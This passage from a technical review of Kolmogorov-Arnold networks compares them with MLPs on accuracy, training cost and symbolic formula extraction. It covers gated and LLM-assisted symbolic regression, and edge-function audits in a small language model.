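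That diagnosis would be risky, because KANs can also fail for other reasons. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the air pressure along the surface of a wing section from the speed and angle of flight. Only 312 of the 2,472 combinations of KAN settings they tried led to a stable result. In most of the others, the gradients, which tell training how to adjust the parameters, grew out of control. The random seed also affected the KAN much more than the MLP.

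Jaraiz and colleagues' best KAN, which used Chebyshev polynomials instead of splines, had a mean squared error of 0.0012 on test data. The MLP reached 0.00097, and a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on the wing, reached 0.00084. In one of the hardest cases, with a shock wave on the wing, the KAN smeared the sudden jump in pressure, which fits the explanation about smoothness. However, the KAN had only 6,875 parameters, compared with 725,249 for the MLP. When they shrank the MLP to a similar size, it did about as well as the KAN or slightly worse. They conclude that neither design is clearly better, though KANs may be preferable where models must be small.

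A test on tabular data seems to favour KANs more strongly. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) compared KANs and MLPs on twelve classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting which students will drop out. The KAN was more accurate on nine of them, and its average accuracy over all twelve was 1.8 percentage points higher. On a dataset about where proteins are located in yeast cells, the KAN scored 47.6% and the MLP 39.5%.

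But on nine of the datasets both networks had two hidden layers of 16 nodes, which gave the KAN about 16 times as many parameters. The MLP also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off nodes to prevent overfitting and can make a network this small perform worse. Toledo and colleagues deliberately left both networks untuned, so their result describes default settings. It is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that MLPs do better on most general datasets once the sizes match. KANs do not always do better even when both networks have the same number of nodes. *InKAN* (2026) compares networks with 64 hidden nodes on three classification datasets. The MLP was more accurate than a standard B-spline KAN on two and about as accurate on the third, with far fewer parameters.

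The clearest demonstration of what tuning does comes from physics. The Skyrme model, a theory of atomic nuclei, treats protons and neutrons as twists in a field. The number of twists, called the charge, cannot change under smooth deformation. In *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark*, Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara (2026) carried out 1,398 training runs in which networks learned to represent this field and minimize its energy.

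With charge 2 and default settings, the best KAN reached an energy of 2.35705, while the best MLP with the tanh activation reached 2.35794. Replacing tanh with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, brought the MLP down to 2.35720, which closed about five-sixths of the gap. Choosing the best learning rate for each network left a difference of 0.00005. When each network trained for 30 seconds, instead of for an equal number of passes, the GELU network was ahead. At 120 seconds there was no clear difference between the two.

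In a harder version, the networks started from twists at random positions. With about 8,000 parameters, KANs found the right solution for charge 3 in 19 of 20 runs, against 13 for MLPs. With about 13,000 parameters, the counts were 17 and 16. Both networks trained for the same number of passes, which took the KANs about four times as long. When Hashimoto and colleagues let the larger MLP train for 660 seconds, close to a KAN's usual time, it succeeded in all 20 runs at charge 3 and all 20 at charge 4. The KANs had succeeded in only 11 or 12 of 20 at charge 4. The KANs still needed fewer parameters at moderate sizes and depended less on good settings.

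Tuning can matter for KANs too. The blog post *Trying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Practice* describes a programmer's attempt to build one from scratch and fit small images. The basic design performed badly until the programmer added features found in pykan's code, including the silu term and an extra weight for each spline. Even then, the best KAN had a loss of 0.0011, compared with 0.0006 for a simple tanh network.

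Some recent evidence favours KANs over MLPs. Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared the two on 27 of the Feynman equations, matching them by parameter count and varying the amount of data. KANs were more accurate from 50 samples upwards. Their average error, scaled to the size of the outputs, was 0.163 against 0.200 for MLPs at 50 samples, and 0.060 against 0.127 at 1,000. On simulated control problems such as balancing a pole, the KANs' advantage peaked at about 42% partway through training and shrank to 7.5% by the end.

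However, the MLPs that Riehl and colleagues tested used only ReLU or sigmoid activations. Changing the activation helped MLPs a lot in the Skyrme tests and in those of Yu and colleagues, so the KANs' lead on the Feynman equations might shrink against MLPs with smoother or learnable activations. Riehl and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Farhad Pourkamali-Anaraki in which MLPs with individual learnable activations could beat KANs when only a few hundred samples were available. Their own result still shows that KANs can learn smooth formulas from less data than commonly used MLPs.

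### The cost of training

The KAN paper reported that KANs train about ten times slower than MLPs with the same number of parameters, a figure that *LTBs-KAN* (2026) still repeats. Newer measurements vary too much to summarize with a single ratio.

| Measurement | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a job-interview dataset (Toledo and colleagues) | 0.93 s | 48 s |
| Training on an email dataset (Toledo and colleagues) | 3.1 s | 7,101 s |
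| 1,000 passes on the Skyrme model (Hashimoto and colleagues) | 21–23 s | 31–118 s |

The networks in these comparisons had different numbers of parameters, which accounts for part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from computing the bumps. *KANtize* (2026) reports that this step can take up to 98% of a trained KAN's prediction time. The Cox–de Boor recursion computes the bumps in stages, and a graphics processor must finish each stage before starting the next. Looking up the values in precomputed tables avoids this wait.

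Speed also depends on the software. Hashimoto and colleagues wrote their own KAN code because pykan spent most of each training step sending small operations to the GPU, and theirs ran 3 to 24 times faster. In *KANLib*'s tests on a CPU, pykan took 206 milliseconds for a batch of predictions, and a version with Gaussian basis functions took 41. *InKAN* computes B-splines from a different formula, which makes its predictions about three times faster than those of a standard fast implementation.

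Specialised chips could save more computation. Only four cubic bumps are non-zero at any input, however fine the grid, but graphics processors usually compute every bump because they are built for dense arithmetic. In *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026) calculate that one edge with G = 50 takes 1,563 operations this way, whereas a circuit designed for KANs could compute only the four non-zero bumps. This would help with prediction more than with training, which needs all the bumps.

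Speed matters less for formula extraction, since the networks are small. But users need to train with several seeds and penalty strengths and retrain after pruning, so a slow network limits how many hypotheses they can try. Speed matters most for proposals to use KANs in larger models. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) finds that, in a small language model, a B-spline KAN also has a higher validation loss than an MLP.

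### What accuracy tests say about extraction

KANs led in only one category, which Yu and colleagues call symbolic formula representing. They calculated outputs from a known formula, trained a network on them, and measured its prediction error. The category is easy to misread because the network did not have to produce the formula. Hou and colleagues describe such results as success in symbolic regression, a term that normally means finding the formula itself.

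Fitting data generated by a formula is much easier than recovering the formula. A network that learned a tanh where the law has a sine could still score very well on an accuracy test over a short interval, but a user who extracted its formula would get the wrong law.

A user also does not need the most accurate network to find a formula. In pykan's tutorial, pruning revealed the right structure while the network still fitted the data poorly. An MLP could easily have fitted the data better without helping the user find the formula.

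The tests therefore undermine the claim that KANs are generally more accurate, but they leave the claim about readability largely open. The rewriting shows how the architecture might help with readability. Each edge function is a block of nine neighbouring numbers in one row of the matrix C. The KAN penalty shrinks whole blocks and pruning deletes them, which leaves a small set of complete one-variable curves. An ordinary penalty on single weights could set most of C to zero and still leave one or two bumps in every block, so every edge would survive with an odd shape.

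A researcher can also apply a block penalty to an MLP with spline activations, but each spline in such a network acts on a weighted sum of the inputs. In relativistic velocity addition, a node might learn a curve in 0.7u − 0.2v, which is harder to recognise than separate curves in u and v. To make the curves readable, the user would also have to drive most of the weights to zero. A fair test of extraction would give both designs the same penalties, pruning and function library, and count how often each returns a formula equivalent to the true one.

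## How reliably the right formula is found

Few studies count how often a KAN yields a formula equivalent to the true one. Most report the prediction error after snapping, or how closely named functions match individual curves, and both can look good even when the formula is wrong. The available evidence suggests that the standard procedure is fragile for networks much larger than the three-curve running example.

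### Why extraction gets harder with size

Automatic snapping saves time by choosing a function for each edge separately, and it saves more on larger networks. The [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN from the electron models has 11 edges, so a library of 20 functions requires 220 fits instead of a test of all 20¹¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, combinations.

This shortcut assumes that the best name for one edge does not depend on the others, which is safe only when every spline is a nearly perfect copy of a library function. Take the network that computes x/y as exp(log x − log y). If the software correctly names the curve for x a logarithm but calls the curve for y a square root, no function on the last edge can produce x/y. Further training then adjusts the rest of the network to compensate. If the last edge is still a spline, it may drift away from an exponential, and the user will then misname it too.

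The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of edges. If the software identifies the function on each edge correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three edges of the running example right 86% of the time, but all 11 edges of the larger network only 57% of the time.

Sometimes the data do not determine the curves. A chain of two edges can compute exp(x²) with a square followed by an exponential, but x⁴ followed by exp(√u) gives the same output. Any steadily rising function can be applied to the first edge's output if the second edge undoes it, and nothing in training favours the recognisable pair. Unless the network has a spare layer, this freedom mostly disappears where two inputs meet at a node, because applying a nonlinear function to x + y² would stop it from being a sum of separate curves in x and y.

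Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a [2, 2, 1, 1] KAN on sin(x + y²), which needs only a [2, 1, 1] network. It fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled a part of the formula. When they let training switch off unneeded edges, the first layer learned x and y², but the network still split the sine across the two remaining layers.

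### How much the result depends on the settings

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, measured how much routine choices affect the outcome. They used ten of the Feynman equations and a library of 25 functions. Each network had one hidden layer with two multiplication nodes and some ordinary addition nodes. Starting from a reference setting of five addition nodes, a penalty strength of 0.01 and three rounds of pruning, they changed one thing at a time. They tried up to 100 addition nodes, penalties from 0.0001 to 0.1, one to five rounds of pruning, and three random seeds.

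Ordinary snapping did badly on some equations that should be easy. The friction law F = μN is a single product, which one multiplication node can compute, and its values in this collection run from 1 to 25. The median squared error across the settings was 9.49, so a typical miss was about 3. For the kinetic energy of a particle, ½m(u² + v² + w²), the squared error averaged 1,310 over three seeds with a standard deviation of 2,210, as happens when one run fails completely.

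Sovrano and colleagues address this problem by testing each candidate function inside the whole network. Their program picks the most important edge that is still a spline and tries 25 candidate functions in its place. For each candidate, it trains the whole network for 100 steps, records the error on held-out data, and restores the network to its earlier state. It then keeps the candidate with the lowest error and moves on to the next edge.

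This takes 2,500 training steps per edge, or 27,500 for a network with 11 edges. It is still far from a full search, since it tries 275 of about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ combinations and never revisits a choice. But it now prefers a function that keeps the network's output accurate over one that matches the edge's curve but makes the output worse.

The table gives the median squared error over the changes in width, penalty and pruning.

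| Equation | Each edge separately | Best version of testing in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, μN | 9.49 | 0.021 |
| Kinetic energy, ½m(u² + v² + w²) | 69.4 | 0.64 |
| Relativistic mass, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²) | 0.074 | 0.0013 |
| Newton's law of gravitation | 0.099 | 0.00025 |
| Electric field of a charge, q/(4πεr²) | 0.00038 | 0.00014 |

Testing candidate functions in the network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations, and the largest reduction was 99.8%. On the other three, ordinary snapping on a KAN with Gaussian bumps in place of splines gave the lowest, so the shape of the basis matters as well as the method of choosing functions.

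These numbers measure prediction error. Sovrano and colleagues compared the formulas themselves only by reading them, partly because equivalent formulas can look different, so they do not report how often the true one appeared. Without noise, the right formula should leave an error close to zero, so a median error of 0.021 on a simple product suggests that many runs chose a wrong function or fitted the constants poorly. The comparison also gave the new method more computing time and switched off pykan's preference for simple functions. Switching it off might have helped ordinary snapping in some cases and hurt it in others.

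### Curves that match no named function

Snapping cannot work if the trained curves do not resemble anything in the library. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* reports that this happens often, and gives sin(x)/x as an example. A KAN with one multiplication node could learn sin x on one edge and 1/x on another. But it could also learn any other curve g(x) on the first edge, as long as it learns sin(x)/(x·g(x)) on the second. The plain KAN in the example was accurate, but neither of its curves matched a short expression.

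The paper proposes a measure of the problem called symbolic fidelity, which is the share of active edges for which a program finds a close enough formula. An edge is active if the variance of its output is at least 1% of the variance of the node it feeds. For each active edge, the program looks for a sum of at most J named functions, with fitted shifts and scales, that stays within a chosen tolerance of the edge's curve. A tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to an R² of at least 0.99, and 0.01 to at least 0.9999.

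In plain KANs, few active edges matched a single named function. When the networks predicted the strength of concrete, their test R² was 0.915, but only 26% of active edges matched at the looser tolerance and essentially none at the stricter one. When they predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting, 3% matched at the looser tolerance.

KANs trained on data from short formulas did not always learn curves that could be read as named functions. On the Nguyen problems, a standard set of such formulas for testing symbolic regression, KANs with three hidden nodes had a median R² of 1.0000, but a single named function matched a median of 45% of their edges at the looser tolerance and 0% at the stricter one. Using sums of three functions raised the median at the looser tolerance to 100%, but a formula with three terms on every edge soon becomes too long to read.

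These KANs kept all their edges, whereas pykan's usual procedure would have pruned many, so a careful user might get better scores. The measure also depends on the chosen list of functions. Since each edge is scored separately, a network can score 100% and still produce an unreadable or wrong formula.

### A classifier with a good fit on every edge

Fits to single edges leave much undetermined, as an application in astronomy shows. Dark matter particles may pass through one another or sometimes collide, and the two kinds of particle should shape galaxy clusters differently. In *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a KAN version of an image-recognition network to tell them apart in simulated clusters. The network had 14,208 parameters and was about 80% accurate, while a standard image network with 13.5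 million parameters did slightly better.

Huang and colleagues then used pykan's function library to approximate the trained network, and reported an R² above 0.99 for every activated node. These fits are much better than those of the plain KANs in the fidelity tests, and all of them meet the tests' looser tolerance. But the paper does not include the combined formula or report how accurately it classifies clusters.

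A formula that fits a curve with an R² of 0.99 has an error of 10% of the curve's standard deviation. Whether that matters depends on how the network uses the curve. If two curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly cancel at a node, their sum might have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Independent errors of 0.1 in each curve would then combine to about 0.14, which is larger than the signal. The natural check is to replace all the curves with their formulas and measure the accuracy again, as Liu and colleagues did for the electron models.

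The paper's physical conclusions do not depend on the formula. Huang and colleagues used numerical derivatives to compute how strongly each pixel affects the classification, and found that the important regions shift and grow as collisions become more frequent. This agrees with theory, but the same calculation works for any differentiable network. They leave a thorough analysis of the symbolic form to future work.

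### Choosing the functions during training

Training can produce curves that match no named function. One remedy is to include named functions in the network from the start. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* does this by making every edge a weighted sum of named functions such as sin x and 1/x, simple polynomials and waves, and an ordinary spline. Each term is multiplied by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probability that each gate is open, and at the end the program keeps only the terms whose probability is above one half. This removes the spline from edges that don't need it but can leave it on edges that the other terms don't fit.

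The gates need a reason to close, which comes from the training objective:

½ log(MSE) + β · k · log(n)/(2n).

Here MSE is the mean squared error, n is the number of training samples, k is the expected number of parameters behind open gates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A named function counts as one parameter and a spline as 15. With 800 samples and β = 1, a named function is worth adding if it cuts the MSE by at least about 0.8%, and a spline if it cuts the MSE by at least about 12%.

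The table compares plain KANs with gated KANs on four sets of measurements. Fidelity here is the share of active edges that a single named function matches with an R² of at least 0.99.

| Prediction task | Test R², plain / gated | Edges kept, plain / gated | Fidelity, plain / gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aircraft wing | 0.911 / 0.912 | 30 / 26 | 14% / 33% |
| Strength of concrete | 0.915 / 0.894 | 448 / 61 | 26% / 82% |
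| Output of a power plant | 0.932 / 0.937 | 25 / 16 | 13% / 50% |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.696 / 0.682 | 30 / 16 | 3% / 25% |

The gated networks also behaved more sensibly in some ways. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages, but the plain KANs predicted a strength loss of more than 1 megapascal at some age for 64% of the recipes, against 9% for the gated networks. In one gated network, the largest contribution to ageing came from a linear function of the logarithm of age, fed into a second function made of a line plus two waves. The combination rises and levels off realistically over the ages in the data, but it is not a plausible physical law and could fall or oscillate at greater ages.

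On the Nguyen problems, where the right answers are known, the gates often reduced accuracy. Over ten problems and three network shapes, plain KANs kept their error below 1% of the output's standard deviation in 29 of 30 cases, and gated KANs did so in 23. The worst case was sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 with three addition nodes and one multiplication node. The gated networks were more readable there, since 92% of their active edges each matched a single named function at the looser tolerance. But they had learned the wrong function, with a median R² of 0.80, while the plain KANs had an R² of 1.0000 and a fidelity of 29%.

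Results on chaotic systems were mixed too. For the Ikeda map, a model of light in an optical cavity, gating cut the parameters by 60% and the prediction error from 0.014 to 0.003. For a simulated food chain, gating increased the error fivefold, and in the typical run the predicted populations lost their chaotic behaviour. A weaker penalty reduced the damage.

Keeping the spline as a fallback helps when the library lacks a function. In a test on sin(x)/x with 1/x left out of the library, the spline learned 1/x almost exactly in three of five runs, so a user could have identified it. A plain KAN's splines never matched 1/x that closely.

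*Symbolic—KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which each unit applies a mixture of named functions to a weighted sum of its inputs. A parameter called the temperature falls during training, which sharpens the mixture until only one function remains. This produces a formula without any snapping, but the weighted sums make the network less like a KAN, whose curves each take one variable.

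Their regression tests cover only two functions of one variable. On x², the network chose a straight line and a square, and the error was 0.001%. On sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x), the error was 0.8%. The network's choices included the sine, the cosine and 1/(1 + x²), which all occur in the target. But the target multiplies the sine by 1/(1 + x²), and the network has no multiplication nodes, so it found a different formula.

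### Learning the size of the network

The example of sin(x + y²) suggests that gates on edges are not enough, because they can remove curves but cannot reduce the number of layers. Bagrow and Bongard, who also developed the gated method above, tested this by attaching an output to every layer and selecting which one to use during training, so that all later layers drop out. Another version added shortcuts from earlier layers to later ones.

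On all ten Nguyen problems, using only gates on the edges made the networks smaller but less accurate. Adding a way to choose the depth generally made them smaller and more accurate than plain KANs. For predicting the strength of concrete, the combination of gates, shortcuts and a choice of output needed 64 edges instead of 351 and had an average error of 4.87 megapascals instead of 4.91. A formula with 64 curves is still too long to understand at a glance. On the food chain problem, the gates again reduced accuracy.

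Slote, Fish and Bollt (2026), in *KANDy*, use a single-layer network, arguing that fitting a function on each edge and then composing the results obscures the overall equation. The user supplies products such as xy as extra inputs. The formula is therefore a sum of one-variable curves, which is easy to read, but the user has to guess which products matter. *KANDy* also claims that standard multiplication nodes cannot handle a term like xy. This seems to conflict with *KAN 2.0*, where a network with such nodes learned xy using only linear functions on its edges.

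### Language models that propose formulas

Harvey, Ruehle and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, tested whether a language model can guess a formula from the shape of a curve, as people often can. Their program gives OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a plot and prompts it for a formula with adjustable constants, then fits the constants by ordinary optimisation and scores the result. Next, it gives the model the same plot with two of the better formulas so far and prompts it for an improvement, repeating this for ten rounds of 25 formulas.

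On 20 randomly generated functions of one variable, the language model found the exact function in 13 cases, and FindFormula, a symbolic regression tool in Mathematica, found it in 8. Where FindFormula failed, it often returned a long polynomial that fitted well but gave no insight. With the language model, the user doesn't have to list the permitted functions in advance, which removes one weakness of snapping.

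The language model's failures show that here too, a close fit is weak evidence that the formula is right. For exp(1.83 − 3.36/x), it returned a combination of a tanh, a logarithm and a power of x that fit nearly perfectly over the range of the data, from 0.1 to 5. At x = 100, the true function is about 6.0, but the returned formula gives roughly −49.

For functions of several variables, Harvey and colleagues train a KAN, ask the language model to name the curve on each edge, and have it simplify the combined formula. This improves the candidates for each edge, but the program still names the edges separately, so mistakes can still add up. A full search took about ten minutes and $0.50 per curve. Harvey and colleagues do not expect to beat the best existing methods, though newer language models would probably do better than GPT-4o. *Symbolic Regression, Sparsification, and Kolmogorov-Arnold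 Networks*, a talk abstract, claims that combining KANs, language models and genetic search scales to many variables, but it gives no figures.

### Tests against ordinary symbolic regression

Most of these repairs have been compared only with other KANs, but someone with a table of data also wants to know whether a KAN does better than a program such as PySR.

*KAN-SR* (Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2025) gives the most favourable evidence for KANs. It counts how often each method recovered the true equation on a benchmark built from the Feynman equations, with inputs drawn from realistic physical ranges. In half of the datasets, some inputs are irrelevant to the output.

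| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-SR | 93.3% | 60% | 12% |
| PySR | 60% | 30% | 4% |
| KAN-SR, with irrelevant inputs | 86.7% | 55% | 10% |
| PySR, with irrelevant inputs | 20% | 5% | 0% |

Of the benchmark's 120 equations (30 easy, 40 medium and 50 hard), KAN-SR recovered 58 and PySR 32. With irrelevant inputs, the counts were 53 and 8. A plausible reason for PySR's larger drop is that a genetic search can easily add an irrelevant variable to a formula, while a KAN's penalty tends to shrink all the curves that start from that variable.

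However, KAN-SR does much more than train a KAN. It first tries a list of simple formulas, such as a product of two variables plus a constant, and stops if one fits. It then trains single-layer KANs whose units either add or multiply their curves. If these fail, it looks for ways to split the problem. For example, if adding the same amount to x and y leaves the output unchanged, the function depends only on x − y, so the program can replace the two variables with one. It tries deep KANs last. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez explain that no single KAN shape suits every formula, even with strong penalties.

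The recovery rates therefore measure the performance of the whole pipeline, and many textbook equations are products that the first step could find without a neural network. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez also took PySR's results from an earlier study by Matsubara and colleagues, and they set the penalties for complicated functions by trial during their experiments. A similarly tuned PySR might narrow the gap, but the advantage with irrelevant inputs is so large that it would probably remain.

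A test on real measurements is harder to interpret. *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) concerns the masses of a family of eight particles that includes the proton and the neutron. Physicists describe each particle by two numbers, its isospin I and its hypercharge Y, and the formula from the 1960s is

M = a + bY + c(I(I + 1) − Y²/4),

with three constants to fit. The KAN had an average error of 1.10 MeV (the energy unit in which physicists state these masses). PySR, given only I and Y, returned 80I² − 189.5Y + 1111.5, with an error of 3.18 MeV. When the researchers gave it I², Y² and I(I + 1) as extra inputs, its error fell to 0.75 MeV, below the KAN's.

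PySR's first formula, which the paper treats as merely empirical, is equivalent to the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula for these particles. The eight particles have only four different combinations of I and Y: (½, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (½, −1). For all four, I(I + 1) − Y²/4 is twice I². PySR's formula gives masses of 942, 1,111.5, 1,191.5 and 1,321 MeV. Fitting the three constants of the textbook formula by least squares to the rounded masses, 939, 1,116, 1,193 and 1,318, gives the same four numbers, with an error of 3.18 MeV, the lowest error any choice of constants can give. If all the errors refer to the same masses, the KAN and the assisted PySR did better only because their formulas had more freedom than the textbook one.

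The paper also reports that the KAN recovered formulas of the right type from parts of the family, while PySR did not. With random errors of 5 MeV added to the masses, the KAN's estimates of the constants varied less than those from ordinary least squares. Both results favour the KAN, but four distinct points give little evidence about which three-constant formula is right, and with one left out, many such formulas fit perfectly. When a method returns the textbook form from so few points, much of its success comes from already being likely to produce such forms.

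A related family of ten particles can distinguish the two formulas. In this family, I always equals 1 + Y/2, so the textbook formula predicts that the masses rise in equal steps, while a formula with I² predicts unequal steps. The measured steps are about 153, 148 and 139 MeV, which favours the textbook formula.

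## Edge functions inside a small language model

The formulas in the earlier sections came from networks with between three and a few hundred edge functions. A language model that uses KANs as its feed-forward blocks has far more. Alves and Vicente, in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, trained such a model and examined all its edge functions. They asked separately whether people can usefully inspect the curves and whether KAN blocks predict text as well as MLPs do.

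### The model and its curves

The main model is a transformer with six layers and about 10 million parameters. Between layers, it represents each token as a list of 384 numbers. An ordinary feed-forward block would expand these to 1,536 numbers, apply a fixed nonlinear function, and shrink the result back to 384. The KAN version connects the 384 inputs to 384 outputs in a single layer, with one curve per edge, for a total of 147,456 edges per block and 884,736 in all six.

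Each grid has only two intervals (G = 2), so with cubic splines each edge has five spline coefficients, plus one weight for its silu term. Across all edges, these six parameters per edge total 5.3 million, more than half of the model's parameters.

The training data, GuppyLM, consist of 60,000 short exchanges with a chatbot that talks like a fish. The vocabulary has 2,393 tokens, and training scores the model only on the chatbot's replies, which are easy to predict. The validation loss was 0.288. This is the average of −log(p) over new text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The corresponding perplexity is e^0.288 ≈ 1.33, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.33 equally likely tokens. A baseline that looks only at the previous token has a loss of 3.55 and a perplexity of about 35.

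Alves and Vicente computed every curve at 200 points across its grid, plus a 5% margin. A KAN block only adds up its edge functions, so the curves describe the block's calculation completely and without approximation.

### Most curves bend, even before training

To measure how far each curve is from a straight line, Alves and Vicente define a nonlinearity score:

NLS(f) = ‖f − f_line‖ / ‖f‖.

Here f_line is the straight line that fits the curve best, and ‖f‖ is the curve's root-mean-square distance from zero. The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A straight line scores 0. Between −1 and 1, the gently bent curve x + 0.3x² scores about 0.15 and x² scores about 0.67.

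An edge counted as nonlinear if it scored above 0.1, and as inactive if its root-mean-square distance from zero was at most 0.01. The median score was 0.281, with 87.8% of the edges nonlinear and only 0.4% inactive. When the nonlinearity threshold was doubled to 0.2, about two-thirds of the edges still counted as nonlinear.

An untrained network gives almost the same result, so these figures don't show that the model learned to use a curve on nearly every connection. Alves and Vicente repeated the audit on models trained on BabyLM, a collection of about 10 million words of child-directed and transcribed speech, and on a KAN of the same design with random coefficients. In the trained models, 88.4% of edges were nonlinear, compared with 88.7% in the random one. The median scores were 0.294 and 0.272, respectively.

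The silu term explains much of this. Between −1 and 1, silu(x) scores about 0.23, and so does any multiple of it, because the score doesn't depend on a curve's height. An edge that has learned nothing is therefore already nonlinear by this measure. Alves's slides about the project, *KAN for Language Models*, give the median score for each of the six layers, and all six lie between 0.279 and 0.282. This uniformity is easier to explain by the edges' shared design than by anything the layers learned.

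An MLP has no edge functions to audit, so Alves and Vicente built a rough substitute. They set all but one of a block's inputs to zero, varied the remaining one, and recorded how each output changed. The resulting curves had a median nonlinearity score of 0.268, close to the KAN's 0.281. In the first block of a larger MLP-based model, the size of the smallest GPT-2 and trained on Wikipedia text, the median was 0.293.

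Despite their similar scores, the KAN block can be read more accurately than the MLP block. Suppose a hidden node in an MLP computes GELU(x + y), where GELU is the usual fixed activation function. The probe returns GELU(x) for one input and GELU(y) for the other. At x = 1 and y = −1 these add up to about 0.68, but the node outputs 0. The probe misses every effect that depends on two inputs together, so Alves and Vicente call it a descriptive reference, not a picture of how the MLP works. In a KAN block, the curves add up to the exact output for any combination of inputs.

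### Matching the curves to named functions

The next test is closer to formula extraction. In each layer, Alves and Vicente took the 50 most active edges and tried to fit each with six functions: a line, a quadratic, a cubic, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), tanh, and x · silu(x). An edge passed if the best fit had an R² above 0.99. In the main audit, 93.3% passed, and 97% passed in a later run. The best fit was usually a cubic.

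The test covers 300 edges, or about one in 2,900. More importantly, an edge with a two-interval grid is almost bound to resemble a cubic. Inside the grid, its spline equals a cubic polynomial plus a multiple of one extra function, which is zero to the left of the middle grid point t and (x − t)³ to the right. The edge's six adjustable numbers are the cubic's four coefficients, the coefficient of the extra function, and the coefficient of the silu term.

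A cubic therefore reproduces four of the six ingredients exactly and comes close on the others. It fits silu between −1 and 1 with an R² above 0.9999. It fits the extra function at t = 0 with an R² of 0.99, the pass mark. A mixture of ingredients can still fall below the pass mark if the cubic parts nearly cancel, but most edges of this kind will look like cubics.

In the random network, about 64% of the most active edges passed the test without any training, compared with about 63% in a random version of the GuppyLM model. Training raised the figure to 93%, so it seems to make the most active curves smoother. But the 93% alone would make the effect of training look much larger than it is.

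Alves and Vicente trained the same network with finer grids to separate what the model learned from the effects of grid resolution. They also ran a functional principal component analysis, which finds a few basic shapes whose weighted sums best reproduce all the curves in a layer. The table gives the share of the curves' variation that the best four shapes account for.

| Grid intervals | Adjustable numbers per edge | Validation loss | Variation covered by four shapes | Active edges that match a named function |
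|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 9 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 14 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 24 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

With two intervals, four shapes are almost certainly enough, because every curve is a sum of the same six functions. The untrained network also reached 99.9%. An earlier draft gave a much lower figure for the untrained network, which made the simple shapes look like a result of training. The published version withdraws that figure because it is impossible to reproduce at this grid size.

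The match with named functions breaks down once the edges can take other shapes. Alves and Vicente conclude that the match is a property of KANs with small grids, not of KAN blocks in general. They describe the first three losses as comparable, but the increase from 0.288 to 0.371 is about seven times the gap between the two-interval KAN and an MLP on the same data. The network with 20 intervals barely learned, even with twice as many training steps.

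The model with the coarsest grid was thus both the best at predicting text and the easiest to read, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants readable curves. But the curves are simple because the design permits little else, so their simplicity is not a discovery about language. Alves and Vicente do not claim to have identified any laws, since a cubic can fit almost any smooth curve on a limited range.

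### Removing the least active edges

The audit's one practical use is to show which edges the model can do without. Alves and Vicente ranked all edges by activity, set the lowest-ranked ones to zero, and measured the loss again. They did the same with the hidden neurons of an ordinary MLP model, ranking them by how strongly they respond to data. The table gives the validation loss after each cut.

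| Share removed | KAN, least active edges | KAN, random edges | MLP, least active neurons | MLP, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 20% | 0.285 | 0.335 | 0.276 | 0.274 |
| 30% | 0.290 | 0.480 | 0.283 | 0.281 |
| 40% | 0.302 | 0.873 | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 1.873 | 0.358 | 0.506 |

Removing 20–25% of the KAN's edges raised the loss by less than 0.005. Removing random edges did far more damage, so the edge ranking clearly carries information. The MLP tolerated similar cuts, so this kind of pruning is not special to KANs. Removing up to 30% of the MLP's neurons at random did slightly less damage than removing the least active ones. A poor ranking could still do harm, since removing the neurons with the smallest weights raised the loss to 0.342 at 30% and 0.808 at 40%.

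The KAN ranking has the advantage of coming directly from the curves, without running any text through the model. However, it is the simple size measure that *KAN 2.0* criticised, and it doesn't show what an edge is for. Removing 25% of the curves still leaves more than 660,000.

### KAN blocks in image models

Researchers first tested the accuracy of KAN blocks on images, using vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process the patches like tokens. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, Yang and Wang (2025) report replacing the MLPs in three sizes of such a model with plain spline KANs. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the smallest scored 64.9%, compared with 72.7% for the original, and the middle one scored 62.9%, compared with 78.8%. The largest failed to train. All three had more than twice as many parameters as the originals.

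Yang and Wang blame the slowness and parameter count of splines, and the standard random starting values, which let signals grow or shrink from layer to layer. They chose new starting values to keep the signals steady, and replaced the splines with ratios of polynomials:

F(x) = (a₀ + a₁x + … + a₅x⁵) / (1 + |b₁x + … + b₄x⁴|).

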